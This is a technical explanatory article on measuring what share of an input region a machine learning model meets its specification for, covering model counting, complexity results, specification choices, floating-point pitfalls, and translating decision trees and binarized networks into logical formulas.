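# Measuring how much of its specification a machine learning model meets

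## What it means to measure how far a model meets a specification

A machine learning model is a function from inputs to outputs that a training algorithm has fitted to examples. An image classifier, for instance, takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. Developers usually judge such a model by its test accuracy, which is the share of labelled examples kept out of training that it labels correctly. Quantitative verification instead takes a written rule for what the model must do and a defined set of inputs, often far too large to list, and computes or bounds the share of those inputs on which the model follows the rule.

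A model's specification is a precise condition stating which outputs are right, or allowed, for which inputs. Some specifications fix the correct output for every input. For a classifier that has to recognise symmetric relations, the mathematical definition of symmetry does this. Other specifications restrict the output only in certain situations. They usually take the form given in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), where the output f(x) must lie in a set D_out whenever the input x lies in a set D_in. For example, a collision-avoidance system for drones might be required not to advise a left turn when another aircraft is close on the left.

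The input region is the bounded set of inputs over which the measurement runs, such as all pictures that differ from a given picture by at most one brightness level per pixel. Each input in the region carries a weight, and the satisfaction rate is the weighted share of the region on which the model meets the specification:

satisfaction rate = (total weight of the inputs on which the model meets the specification) ÷ (total weight of the input region)

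The violation rate is one minus the satisfaction rate. By convention, every input usually has the same weight, and each rate is then one count divided by another. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the violation rate as the number of violating inputs divided by the number of inputs to which the rule applies. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) points out that such a ratio is also the probability that an input drawn uniformly at random has the property in question. Real inputs are seldom uniformly distributed, so an analyst can instead take the weights from the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in use.

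### Sample, existence and share

Test accuracy describes how a model did on a sample. How well it predicts performance on other inputs depends on how closely the sample resembles them. Usman, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2021), in *QuantifyML*, start from the observation that held-out data may cover the desired input space poorly. Rare kinds of input are especially easy to miss. Geldenhuys, Dwyer and Visser (2012), in *Probabilistic Symbolic Execution*, consider a short function that takes three integers between −1,000 and 1,000 as the sides of a triangle and classifies it. Only 1,000 of the 2,001³ possible inputs are equilateral, about one in eight million, so a tester who draws inputs at random would probably need millions of draws to find one.

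Ordinary verification checks whether any input in the region violates the specification. If the verifier proves that none does, counting violations would add nothing. If it finds a violation, it returns one counterexample. Marzari and colleagues see this as a limitation because the analyst does not learn how many other violations there are, or how likely the system is to encounter one. Two models that each fail somewhere receive the same verdict, so the verdict does not help in choosing between them. Baluta and colleagues add that neural network training is itself a random process, and that designers generally claim only that their systems behave well with high probability. On that view, it is hardly surprising that some input violates the specification, and it is more useful to know how many do.

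Measuring the share of inputs that violate the specification distinguishes a model that fails on almost no inputs from one that fails on almost all of them. However, a trivial violation counts as much as a dangerous one unless the analyst writes the difference into the specification or the weights. A low rate can also leave many violations. On 49 binary inputs, a violation rate of one in a million still means more than 500 million violating inputs. Where the inputs are real numbers, isolated points can violate the specification even when the rate is zero, because a single point has no volume. A violation rate of zero proves that no violation exists only if the region contains finitely many inputs and each has a weight above zero.

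### An example small enough to check by hand

For example, a model might have three binary inputs, a, b and c. Its specification is to output 1 when at least two inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, but the trained model has learned to output the value of a. The input region consists of all eight input combinations, weighted equally.

| Input (abc) | Required output | Model's output | Outcome | In the test set |
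|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | true negative | yes |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | true negative | |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | true negative | |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | false negative | |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | false positive | |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | true positive | |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | true positive | yes |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | true positive | yes |

"Positive" and "negative" refer to the model's output, and "true" and "false" refer to whether that output matches the specification. The model's output matches the specification on six inputs (three true positives and three true negatives) and differs from it on the other two. Its satisfaction rate is 6/8, or 75%, and its violation rate is 25%.

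Suppose the developers' test set is 111, 110 and 000. The model scores 100% on it. A tester who picked three different inputs at random from the eight would see a perfect score more than a third of the time, because 20 of the 56 possible choices avoid both violations. A verifier would report that a violation exists and return either 100 or 011.

Another model outputs 1 when c is 1 and at least one of a and b is 1. It errs only on 110, so its satisfaction rate is 87.5%, but it scores two out of three on the same test set. Test accuracy therefore ranks the worse model higher, and a verifier returns the same "yes" for both. The satisfaction rate ranks them correctly if the eight inputs matter equally. If 110 made up half of the inputs the system received in use, and the other seven shared the rest evenly, the model that errs only on 110 would fail half of the time and the cruder model about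 one time in seven.

### Why counting violations is harder than finding one

A table can list eight inputs, but listing every input quickly becomes impractical as the number grows. *A Study of the Learnability of Relational Properties* (Usman, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the method MCML, describes classifiers that read a directed graph as a grid of yes-or-no entries, one for each ordered pair of nodes. A graph with four nodes has 16 entries, which gives 65,536 possible grids. A graph with seven nodes has 49 entries, which gives 2⁴⁹ possible grids, and a computer that checked a million of them a second would need about eighteen years to check them all.

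Logic offers a way around the list. An analyst can write a formula that is true exactly when an input violates the specification, and leave the search to a solver. The model that outputs a goes wrong when b and c both differ from a. With ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", that condition is

(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (a ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c)

The two brackets on the left are both true only if a and b differ, and the two on the right only if a and c differ. The formula is in conjunctive normal form (CNF), the standard format for solvers. A CNF formula is a series of clauses joined by "and", where each clause consists of variables or negated variables joined by "or".

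Satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes a formula true. A SAT solver working on the formula above can stop as soon as it reaches a = 1, b = 0, c = 0. Since the formula describes violations, verifiers report SAT when they have found a violation and UNSAT when they have proved that none exists. Model counting means finding how many assignments make the formula true. Here the answer is 2, and dividing by the 8 possible inputs gives the violation rate of 25%. In logic, a "model" is a satisfying assignment, not a trained model, so "solution" is the safer term. Translations of larger trained models into CNF usually introduce helper variables, so the counter has to treat solutions as different only if they differ on the model's inputs, which is called projected model counting.

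A counter can find the number of solutions without visiting them one by one. If a formula over 49 variables requires only that the variable a be false, the other 48 are free, so the formula has 2⁴⁸ solutions and no search is needed. Counting is harder for real formulas because they relate their variables in more complicated ways.

Complexity theory measures difficulty by how the necessary work grows with the size of the problem. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a short piece of evidence is enough to confirm a "yes" quickly. Satisfiability is one of them, because checking a proposed solution only takes a pass through the clauses. No known method finds solutions quickly for every formula, and satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*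 places neural network verification in the same NP-complete class for the most popular designs and safety properties.

The class #P (read "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, where the task is to find how many pieces of evidence there are. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, as Geldenhuys and colleagues note, because a count above zero already shows that a solution exists. It also appears to be much harder. The input 100 proves that the worked example contains a violation, but proving that it contains exactly two also requires ruling out the other six inputs, and no general way to do this with a short proof is known for large formulas. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. Every clause in the formula above has two members. For formulas of this kind, a fast method finds a solution whenever one exists, however many variables there are, but counting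 the solutions is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in #P.

Exact counting is also hard for neural networks. Baluta and colleagues show how to turn any CNF formula into a network and a property that is satisfied by exactly as many inputs as the formula has solutions. A fast exact method for counting those inputs could therefore quickly count the solutions of any CNF formula. Marzari and colleagues prove #P-completeness for general networks with finely divided inputs, again by matching solutions to violating inputs one for one. They needed a separate proof because the counting version of an NP-complete problem is not automatically #P-complete.

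Estimating the count to within a fixed factor is still at least as hard as answering the existence question, because such an estimate is zero exactly when the true count is zero. All of these results concern the worst case, though, and the formulas that come from actual models may be much easier. The MCML paper argues that current counters can handle very large input spaces despite the theoretical complexity.

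### From program reliability to neural networks

Counting came to machine learning from the analysis of ordinary software. Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of values and collects, for each path through the code, the conditions an input must meet to take that path. In 2012, Geldenhuys and colleagues added a model counter to this technique to calculate the probability of each path. In *Reliability Analysis in Symbolic Pathfinder*, Filieri, Păsăreanu and Visser (2013) sorted the paths into successes and failures and weighted the inputs by expected use to calculate the program's reliability. Păsăreanu later co-wrote *QuantifyML*. *Q-KLEE*, an undated draft on making such counting more efficient for programs, continues this work.

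In 2019 Baluta and colleagues built NPAQ, a tool for binarized neural networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1. Its estimates are guaranteed to lie within a chosen factor of the true count, with a probability that the analyst also chooses. MCML, which appeared at a programming-languages conference in 2020, evaluates decision trees, models that reach their output through a series of simple tests. It compares a tree with a formula for the correct label of every input and counts the true and false positives and negatives. In 2021 QuantifyML extended this to neural networks and to trees with non-binary inputs or more than two output labels, by first translating each trained model into a C program. The paper also applied counting to safety rules and to robustness, the requirement that inputs close to a given input receive the same label. In 2023 Marzari and colleagues stated the counting problem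 for neural networks in general, without using CNF. Their exact method divides the input region into parts and runs an existing yes-or-no verifier on each.

When inputs are real numbers with a probability distribution over them, violations can't be counted one by one, so researchers bound the probability of a violation instead. Such methods go back at least to 2019. Earlier work, including that of Boetius and colleagues, tightened the bounds by dividing the input region. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) instead splits the problem by whether a chosen neuron receives a negative or a non-negative value. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input region, but uses sampled points near the border between safe and unsafe inputs to decide where to cut. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and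 Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) bounds the probability that a property holds by carrying imprecise probabilities, which are ranges rather than single values, through the network. It leaves a computational implementation to future work.

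## Writing the specification and choosing which inputs count

Before running any tool, an analyst has to choose a condition to count and a region of inputs to count over. In the formulas below, M(x) is the trained model's output on input x, T(x) is the correct output, and #[…] is the number of inputs in the region that meet the condition in brackets.

### A correct answer for every input

The most complete specification is a ground-truth predicate, a formula that gives the correct label for every input in the region. For each label l, it sorts the inputs into four groups:

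- true positives: TP = #[T(x) = l and M(x) = l]
- false positives: FP = #[T(x) ≠ l and M(x) = l]
- true negatives: TN = #[T(x) ≠ l and M(x) ≠ l]
- false negatives: FN = #[T(x) = l and M(x) ≠ l]

MCML and QuantifyML calculate the usual test-set measures from these counts. Accuracy is (TP + TN) divided by the sum of all four counts. Precision is TP ÷ (TP + FP), the share of the model's positive answers that are right. Recall is TP ÷ (TP + FN), the share of real positives that the model finds. The F1-score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either precision or recall is low. All four measures equal 75% for the three-input model in the previous section that outputs a.

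Accuracy equals the satisfaction rate when there are two labels, but with more labels, the accuracy for a single label can be much higher than the satisfaction rate. Suppose three labels are equally common, and a model always gets the first right but always mistakes the second and third for each other. Its satisfaction rate is one third, but its accuracy for the first label is 100%, because every confused input is a true negative for that label.

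Precision and recall matter most when positives are rare. With seven nodes, about 6.1 million of the 2⁴⁹ possible grids, or about one in 92 million, describe a non-strict order, a relation that behaves like "is part of". A model that always answers "no" therefore has a satisfaction rate above 99.99999% and a recall of zero.

To supply a ground-truth predicate, someone must already be able to state the right answer as a formula. In the MCML paper, Usman and colleagues wrote 16 properties of relations in Alloy, a software design language based on logic. An equivalence relation needs three short conditions: every node relates to itself, every link runs both ways, and two links in a row imply a direct one. Anyone who has such a formula could run it in place of the trained model, so the method is better suited to controlled experiments on what models learn than to everyday products. Usman and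 colleagues name the need for this formula as the method's main limitation and suggest that an approximate formula could still be useful. The counts would then measure agreement with the approximation, and a mistake in it could cause correct answers to be counted as wrong or wrong answers as correct.

Most perception tasks have no formula that defines the correct output. People can recognise a dog in a photograph, but nobody can write a condition on pixel values that holds for exactly the photographs that show one. In the *QuantifyML* paper, Usman and colleagues call such a specification infeasible for arbitrary images. Analysts of image classifiers therefore have to use weaker specifications.

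### Rules that cover some of the inputs

QuantifyML measures an input-output rule, written "Pre implies Post" for its conditions on the input and the output, as

#[Pre(x) and Post(M(x))] ÷ #[Pre(x)]

The denominator contains only inputs that meet Pre. In ordinary logic, an implication is also true wherever Pre is false, so measuring how often it holds over the whole region would credit the model for inputs to which the rule does not apply. If Pre holds for 1% of the region and the model breaks the rule on all of those inputs, the formula above gives 0%, while counting the implication over the whole region gives 99%.

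Engineers who know the application can usually write such rules without knowing the best output for every input. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, turns sensor readings about the drone and nearby aircraft into one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier researchers had written ten rules for its networks, and QuantifyML uses nine of them. A set of rules can still miss bad behaviour. For example, a network that always advised "clear of conflict" would satisfy every rule that only forbids a turn.

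### The region around one labelled input

To measure robustness around one input x₀ with the known label l (local robustness), QuantifyML lets each input value move by at most ε and computes

Robustness_ε = #[M(x) = l] ÷ (number of inputs in the region around x₀)

The specification needs one human label, l, for the input x₀ and the assumption that l stays correct when x₀ changes slightly. An analyst could instead use the model's own output on x₀ as l, but then a model that gives x₀ and all nearby inputs the same wrong label would score 100%.

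Baluta and colleagues use a different distance. Their images have 100 pixels, each black or white, and NPAQ counts the images that differ from x₀ in at most k pixels and receive a different label:

(number of pixels where x differs from x₀) ≤ k, and M(x) ≠ M(x₀)

There are 5,051 images within two flips of x₀, counting x₀ itself, and 75,287,520 with exactly five flips. The published percentages for k = 3, 4 and 5 use the number of images with exactly k flips as the denominator, although the formula also allows images with fewer flips. The difference is modest at k = 5, because about 95% of the images within five flips have exactly five. In a region with many inputs, nearly all of them lie close to the outer edge, so a rate that weights every input equally mostly describes the largest permitted changes.

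QuantifyML uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image, and lets every pixel change by up to one brightness level. The published size of the region around a "1" is 9.59 × 10²⁴⁷ images. This equals 3⁶⁸ × 2⁷¹⁶, the size expected if 68 pixels could move up or down and the other 716 were already at an end of the brightness scale and could move only one way. If all images in this region count equally, a typical one differs from the original in about 400 pixels, so the rate at which the model meets the specification in this region gives little information about changes to two or three pixels.

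Choosing the central images also reintroduces sampling. QuantifyML used one random image for each digit, and Baluta and colleagues averaged over 30 test images. Each local count covers its whole region, but the average describes other images only as well as the chosen ones represent them.

### Two models instead of a correct answer

Where nobody can write T(x), an analyst can still compare two trained models, M₁ and M₂. MCML's Diff measure is the share of inputs on which their outputs differ:

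diff = #[M₁(x) ≠ M₂(x)] ÷ (number of inputs in the region)

Each model serves as the reference for the other, so nobody has to supply a specification. Usman and colleagues suggest using the measure to decide whether a compressed model can replace a larger one, or whether to upgrade a deployed model.

Two models can agree and both be wrong, but diff limits how far apart their satisfaction rates can be. If one model is right on 95% of inputs and the two disagree on 2%, the other is right on between 93% and 97%. Models with similar rates can still disagree often. The two small models in the previous section have similar rates, with one wrong on two of the eight inputs and the other wrong on one, but they disagree on three inputs because they share no errors.

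Rare positives also distort diff. MCML showed that two trees trained to recognise one-to-one relations on 14 nodes disagreed on just under 1% of all grids, but both trees accepted fewer than 1% of the grids that at least one of them accepted. Publishing the counts for all four combinations of answers is therefore better than publishing diff alone.

### Trojan triggers and fairness

A trojan attack trains a network to give the attacker's chosen label whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Baluta and colleagues measure its success as

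#[x contains the trigger and M(x) = the attacker's label] ÷ #[x contains the trigger]

When the specification describes a trojan's behavior, a high rate is undesirable. Attackers can write this specification because they know their trigger, but a defender who suspects a trojan usually cannot. The rate also needs a baseline, because a network without the trojan would still give the attacker's label to some images containing the trigger.

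The fairness formulas compare two people who are identical except for a sensitive feature, such as gender. If z stands for all the other features, and s₁ and s₂ for the two values of the sensitive one, NPAQ counts the profiles z that meet each of these conditions:

- M(z, s₁) = M(z, s₂): the change makes no difference
- M(z, s₂) > M(z, s₁): the change raises the prediction
- M(z, s₂) < M(z, s₁): the change lowers the prediction

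Whoever writes the formulas has to choose the sensitive features but doesn't need to know the correct prediction for any profile. The formulas express only one idea of fairness, and Baluta and colleagues acknowledge wide debate over which idea is right. A network that ignores gender but relies on an occupation held mostly by men would meet the equality condition on every profile.

### Bounds, steps and meaningless inputs

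Counting requires a finite region, so the analyst has to set a size limit, called the scope in Alloy. A relation on n nodes is reflexive if every node relates to itself, which is true of one grid in 2ⁿ. A model that always answers "not reflexive" is thus right on 93.8% of grids with four nodes and 99.2% of grids with seven, though the model is no better. For each property, the MCML study used the smallest scope that gave enough positive examples, which ranged from 5 nodes for reflexive relations to 20 for equivalence relations. Its rates for different properties therefore refer to very different regions.

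Continuous inputs also need a step size. Suppose a model has one input between 0 and 1 and fails when the input is strictly between 0.52 and 0.58, which is 6% of the range. With steps of 0.1, no grid point falls in the failing interval, so the measured violation rate is zero. Steps of 0.01 give 5 violations in 101 points, or 5.0%, and steps of 0.001 give 5.9%. Finer steps take much more computation when there are several inputs. Five inputs with 101 points each have more than ten billion combinations.

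Some networks receive inputs that are already coarse. Baluta and colleagues trained theirs on MNIST images shrunk to 10 × 10 black-or-white pixels, and on census records in which they sorted numbers such as age into groups. A count can cover every input such a network accepts, but it contains no information about differences within a group.

A region can also include meaningless inputs. NPAQ's census networks encode race, which has five categories, in three bits, so three of the eight possible bit patterns match no category. The project page *NPAQ* lists the extra constraints that exclude such patterns for marital status, occupation, relationship and race. Only about 38% of the combined bit patterns for these four features are valid, so without the constraints most of the count would come from impossible records. But each constraint covers only one feature, so the region still includes a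 divorced person whose relationship field is "husband".

Choosing which inputs count is harder for images. Nearly all of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-or-white images with 100 pixels look like random noise, and no formula separates the readable digits from the rest. Baluta and colleagues counted trojan success over 2⁹⁶ images, fixing four pixels and letting the other 96 vary, so their rate mostly reflects the network's behaviour on noise. Using a region around a real image avoids much of this problem, but covers only images close to that one.

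### Symmetry breaking

Swapping the numbers of two nodes in a graph changes the grid but not the graph's structure. To save work, Alloy can add symmetry-breaking conditions to a formula, which remove many of these renumbered copies. Adding these conditions also restricts which inputs are counted.

An equivalence relation divides the nodes into groups. With four nodes, 15 grids represent equivalence relations, but they have only five distinct structures. Six of the grids have one pair and two single nodes, and just one puts all four nodes together. A plain count therefore gives the structure with one pair six times the weight of the single large group. With symmetry breaking on, Alloy lists one grid for each structure, so all five have equal weight. The plain count is the natural choice if node numbers vary freely in use, and the reduced count is the natural choice if only the structure matters.

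In larger cases, Alloy's conditions usually remove only some of the copies. *CRNs Exposed* (2019), which uses Alloy to explore networks of chemical reactions, notes that the default setting does not guarantee complete removal. Usman and colleagues report a 1,160-fold reduction for binary trees with seven nodes, compared with the 5,040-fold reduction that complete symmetry breaking would give. How many copies of each structure remain depends on the tool's internal method, so another tool or setting can produce a different rate.

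Judging by their scores for antisymmetric relations on five nodes, the default setting shrinks the region from 33.6 million grids to about 2.2 million. One decision tree they trained on the reduced data found 99.6% of the positives in the reduced region but 22.4% in the full one.

### Why a count of floating-point numbers is not a volume

Most programs store real numbers as doubles, a 64-bit format. Apart from zero and the very smallest values, a positive double has the form

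(1 + f/2⁵²) × 2ᵉ

where f is a whole number from 0 to 2⁵² − 1. The exponent e runs from −1022 to 1023, as Exploring Binary's *The Spacing of Binary Floating-Point Numbers* explains. Each value of e thus provides 2⁵² doubles, and they fill the interval from 2ᵉ up to the next power of two. Wizard Zines' *the floating point number line* pictures these intervals as windows: the one from 1 to 2 contains as many doubles as the one from 0.25 to 0.5, though it is four times as wide.

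There are 1,022 such windows between 0 and 1, and zero and the very smallest values fill one more block of the same size. The window from 0.5 to 1 therefore covers half the interval but holds only one in 1,023 of its doubles.

| Inputs between 0 and 1 | Share of the length | Share of the doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.001) to 0.25 | 24.9% | 0.8% |
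| 0 to 2⁻¹⁰ | 0.1% | 99.0% |

If a model takes inputs between 0 and 1 and fails on every input from 0.5 upwards, its violation rate is 50% measured by length, but 0.1% if every double counts as one input. If the model fails only below 2⁻¹⁰, the rates are 0.1% by length and 99% by counting doubles.

Random testing would not reproduce the counter's figures. Programs commonly draw a random number between 0 and 1 by picking a whole number and dividing it by a fixed power of two, as *Are We There Yet?* (2021) describes in a study of attacks on privacy systems. The results are evenly spaced, so about half of them are above 0.5. A tester and a counter could therefore get completely different results for the same model over the same interval, even if neither makes an arithmetic error.

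A count of bit patterns includes zero twice, because zero has a positive and a negative form, which The Floating-Point Guide's *Floating Point Numbers* says programs must treat as equal. Other patterns stand for infinity, and an analyst has to exclude them with explicit bounds.

The problem may affect published figures. Some of QuantifyML's counts for its ACAS Xu aircraft network exceed 10⁹⁴. The network has five inputs, and five 32-bit numbers allow only about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ combinations, so these counts must cover 64-bit patterns. If the patterns encode double-precision floating-point numbers, the percentages are shares of bit patterns and could differ greatly from the shares of flight situations by volume.

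### Weighted counting and its cost

The remedy is to weight the inputs unequally and add up the weights, instead of counting each input as one. To turn a count of doubles into a volume, the analyst weights each double x by its distance to the next one, which is 2ᵉ⁻⁵² for x in the window [2ᵉ, 2ᵉ⁺¹). The 2⁵² doubles in that window then have a total weight of 2ᵉ, which is the window's length.

All doubles in a window have the same weight, so the analyst can run an ordinary counter on each window and add up the weighted results. This takes 1,023 counts for one input between 0 and 1, but about 10¹⁵ for five inputs, because every combination of windows needs a separate count. Leaving out all values below 2⁻²⁰ reduces the five-input total to 3.2 million counts and ignores at most 0.0005% of the volume. It is often simpler to build the region from evenly spaced numbers, as random-number generators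 do. A plain count then approximates the volume, but it misses any violation that falls between those numbers.

Weights can also reflect how often inputs occur. If a, b and c in the three-input example are each independently 1 with probability 0.9, the violating inputs 100 and 011 have weights 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. The violation rate falls from 25% with equal weights to 9%. Counters that accept a weight for each variable can multiply these probabilities while counting. Baluta and colleagues weight all inputs equally in NPAQ and describe this extension as future work.

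The features of real inputs are seldom independent, and giving each variable its own weight cannot express that two features tend to occur together. *Quantifying Dynamic Leakage* (2019), which measures how much secret information a program's output reveals, handles non-uniform inputs by listing the solutions and adding up their probabilities. This loses the main advantage of a model counter, which is that it can count solutions without visiting each one. Adding extra variables can instead make an input with weight 3 produce three solutions, but the formula grows with the precision of the weights. Both methods also require knowing how often the system will meet each input, which has to be estimated separately.

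### What to state beside a reported rate

A reader needs the following details to interpret a satisfaction or violation rate:

- the counted condition as a formula, who supplied it, and whether meeting it is good or bad
- the denominator: the whole region, only the inputs that meet a precondition, or only those at an exact distance
- the limits of the region, including its size, the step between values, the number format and any inputs excluded as invalid
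- for local robustness, the central inputs and how the analyst chose them
- the weights, and any symmetry breaking together with the tool and setting that applied it
- all four counts, if one of the labels is rare
- whether the count is exact and, if not, its error bound and confidence

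## Translating a trained model into a logical formula

A model counter works on a formula, so the analyst also has to turn the trained model into one. QuantifyML translates a decision tree trained with the Python library scikit-learn, or a neural network trained with the Python library Keras, into a C program. CBMC, a checker for C programs, then converts the program into equations over bit vectors, which are fixed-length sequences of binary digits, and converts these equations into CNF clauses.

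### From a tree to C, and from C to clauses

Take a decision tree with two binary inputs, x and y, that outputs 1 when they are equal. In C it is a pair of nested tests:

```c
if (x) { if (y) out = 1; else out = 0; }
else   { if (y) out = 0; else out = 1; }
```

The code around these lines does not fix the values of x and y, so the analysis covers every combination. The analyst writes the input region as an assumption and the specification as an assertion. CBMC searches for violations, so its formula describes the inputs that meet the assumption and violate the assertion. To count the inputs that the tree labels 0, the analyst therefore asserts that `out` is 1.

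*Quantifying Software Reliability via Model-Counting* uses the same two statements to measure ordinary C programs. It counts the inputs that break the assertion and, separately, the inputs that the assumption excludes. In one example, the assumption excludes all negative numbers, which are half the input space.

CBMC gives each assignment to `out` its own variable and then joins the branches. In simplified form, the tree becomes three equations, and the failed assertion adds a fourth:

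| Equation | Clauses |
|---|---|
| p = y (the answer if x is 1) | (¬p ∨ y) ∧ (p ∨ ¬y) |
| q = ¬y (the answer if x is 0) | (¬q ∨ ¬y) ∧ (q ∨ y) |
| out = p if x is 1, otherwise q | (¬x ∨ ¬p ∨ out) ∧ (¬x ∨ p ∨ ¬out) ∧ (x ∨ ¬q ∨ out) ∧ (x ∨ q ∨ ¬out) |
| out = 0 | (¬out) |

The nine clauses contain five variables and have two solutions, one with x = 1 and y = 0, the other with x = 0 and y = 1.

A formula cannot contain a loop, so CBMC, a bounded model checker, copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times. The networks that QuantifyML handles perform the same number of multiplications and additions for every input, so the analyst can choose a bound that covers every input. If the bound is too low, the formula leaves out the runs that need more steps, and the count may be too small. CBMC has an option that checks whether the bound is high enough.

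Formulas for arithmetic grow quickly. Adding two binary numbers takes one circuit per digit, and each circuit needs 14 clauses and two new variables, so adding two 32-bit whole numbers takes 448 clauses. A neuron that takes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image as input performs 784 additions, which take about 351,000 clauses, not counting the multiplications. Floating-point addition needs more clauses because the circuit also has to align the two numbers and round the result.

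### Helper variables and projected counting

The variables p, q and out in the example are helper variables. The Tseitin transformation, the standard way to convert a large formula into CNF, adds one for each intermediate result. Without them, the converter would have to multiply out the whole formula, which can make it exponentially longer.

In the example the inputs fix the value of every helper variable, so the number of solutions is right. Many encodings are looser. For example, an encoder might need to express that two inputs, a and c, are both 1, using a comparator with two outputs: m for "at least one is 1" and n for "both are 1". It could write

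(¬n ∨ a) ∧ (¬n ∨ c) ∧ (¬m ∨ a ∨ c) ∧ n

These clauses force a and c to be 1, but m can be 0 or 1, so the formula has two solutions although only one input meets the condition. A SAT solver would still answer the yes-or-no question correctly, so encoders for ordinary verification can leave such variables free. With 20 free helper variables like m, a plain count would be about a million times too high.

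Projected model counting solves this problem by comparing solutions only on the model's inputs, which the analyst lists for the counter. The formula above has one solution when projected onto a and c.

Baluta and colleagues, who use a comparator like this one as their example, name the property that makes projection safe. An encoding is equicardinal to the original formula if it meets two conditions:

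- every solution of the original formula extends to at least one solution of the encoding
- every solution of the encoding, with the helper variables removed, is a solution of the original formula

The first condition prevents the encoding from losing solutions, and the second prevents it from adding any, so the projected count equals the original count. Ordinary solvers need only the weaker property of equisatisfiability, meaning the encoding has a solution exactly when the original does.

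Baluta and colleagues also prove that an analyst can encode the network and the specification separately and join the results with "and", as long as the two encodings share no helper variables. If one encoding defined a helper variable h as a and the other defined it as ¬a, the joined formula would have no solutions.

Usman and colleagues warn in the MCML paper that the Tseitin transformation can change the number of solutions, while Baluta and colleagues list it as a familiar equicardinal encoding. Both statements can be true because they concern different counts. When the encoder defines each helper variable in both directions, as in the table above, even the plain count is correct. Shorter versions that keep only one direction can raise the plain count but don't change the projected count.

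An analyst can count the inputs that the tree labels 1 by changing the last clause from (¬out) to (out), which gives the correct answer, 2. Negating the whole nine-clause formula would give 4, even with projection, because every input satisfies the negation with some wrong value of p.

An input can also drop out of the formula. The three-input model in the opening example outputs the value of a, so its formula for "the output is 1" is (a). This formula has four solutions when counted over a, b and c, which is the right number, but only one when counted over a alone.

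### A direct translation for decision trees

MCML needs neither C nor helper variables to translate a tree. Each path from the top of a decision tree to an answer is a series of conditions joined by "and", and each input follows exactly one path. In the example tree, two paths lead to "true": x ∧ y, and ¬x ∧ ¬y. An input receives the answer "false" exactly when it follows neither of them. Negating a path turns its "ands" into "ors", so the formula for "false" is

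(¬x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (x ∨ y)

This is already in CNF. For the "true" formula, MCML negates the two "false" paths instead, which gives (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y).

So two clauses over two variables replace nine clauses over five. A tree with n leaves and k inputs needs at most n clauses of at most k members each. Joining the "true" paths with "or" and multiplying them out could produce far more clauses: ten paths with five conditions each could produce 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million.

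The QuantifyML paper compares the two routes on decision trees and finds that MCML's is faster. MCML skips the program analysis, and the tree adds nothing to the formula except clauses over the inputs. However, MCML handles only binary inputs and two labels. It does not cover a test such as "pixel brightness is at most 127", which compares a number several bits long with a threshold. Its method would work for more labels if the encoder negated every path that ends in a different label.

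Even MCML's formulas usually contain helper variables, because the ground-truth predicate adds its own. Alloy's formula for equivalence relations on 20 nodes has 18,666 variables and 27,202 clauses, but only 400 variables are entries in the grid. Projecting onto those 400 is therefore still the safe choice.

### Binarized networks

Binarized networks are easier to translate than ordinary ones. A neuron inside such a network receives inputs of +1 or −1, multiplies them by weights of +1 or −1, adds the results, rescales the sum, and outputs +1 if the outcome is at least zero and −1 otherwise. Baluta and colleagues work through a neuron with three inputs that outputs +1 when

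0.8 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 + 0.37) + 2 ≥ 0

This simplifies to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ −0.87. To express this in bits, let b₁ be 1 when x₁ is +1 and 0 when x₁ is −1, and likewise for the others. The condition then becomes b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≥ 1.065. Since a sum of bits is a whole number, we can replace 1.065 with 2 without approximation, so the neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least two of the three bits are 1.

Every neuron in the internal layers reduces to a rule of the form "at least c of these n bits are 1". NPAQ turns each rule into CNF by describing a circuit that sorts the bits, with the 1s first, and checks whether the c-th sorted bit is 1. The comparator in the previous example is the smallest such circuit. For the final layer, NPAQ compares the scores of every pair of labels. The whole formula grows in proportion to the size of the network.

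*Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same rules but builds binary decision diagrams instead of CNF. A binary decision diagram is a flowchart that tests the inputs in a fixed order and merges branches whenever the remaining tests are the same. A diagram for "at least k of n bits" only has to track the number of 1s so far, so it needs roughly (n − k) × k nodes. For "at least 50 of 100", that is about 2,500 nodes, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs.

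Once the diagram for the whole network is complete, a single pass through it gives the exact count, with no helper variables to project away. Combining the diagrams of many neurons is difficult because the result can become very large. The tool BNNQuanalyst reduces this problem by carrying the input region forward through the network, so that each part of the diagram covers only values that can occur. In the robustness tests of Zhang and colleagues, it was on average hundreds of times faster than the approximate CNF counting they compared it with.

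### Quantized networks

Quantized networks store each value in a small number of bits, usually more than one. *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks* (Downing, Eiers and colleagues) presents VerQ2, a tool for networks that use fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of binary digits after the point. Its tests use eight-bit numbers with four bits after the point, so the stored integer 44 represents 44/16, or 2.75.

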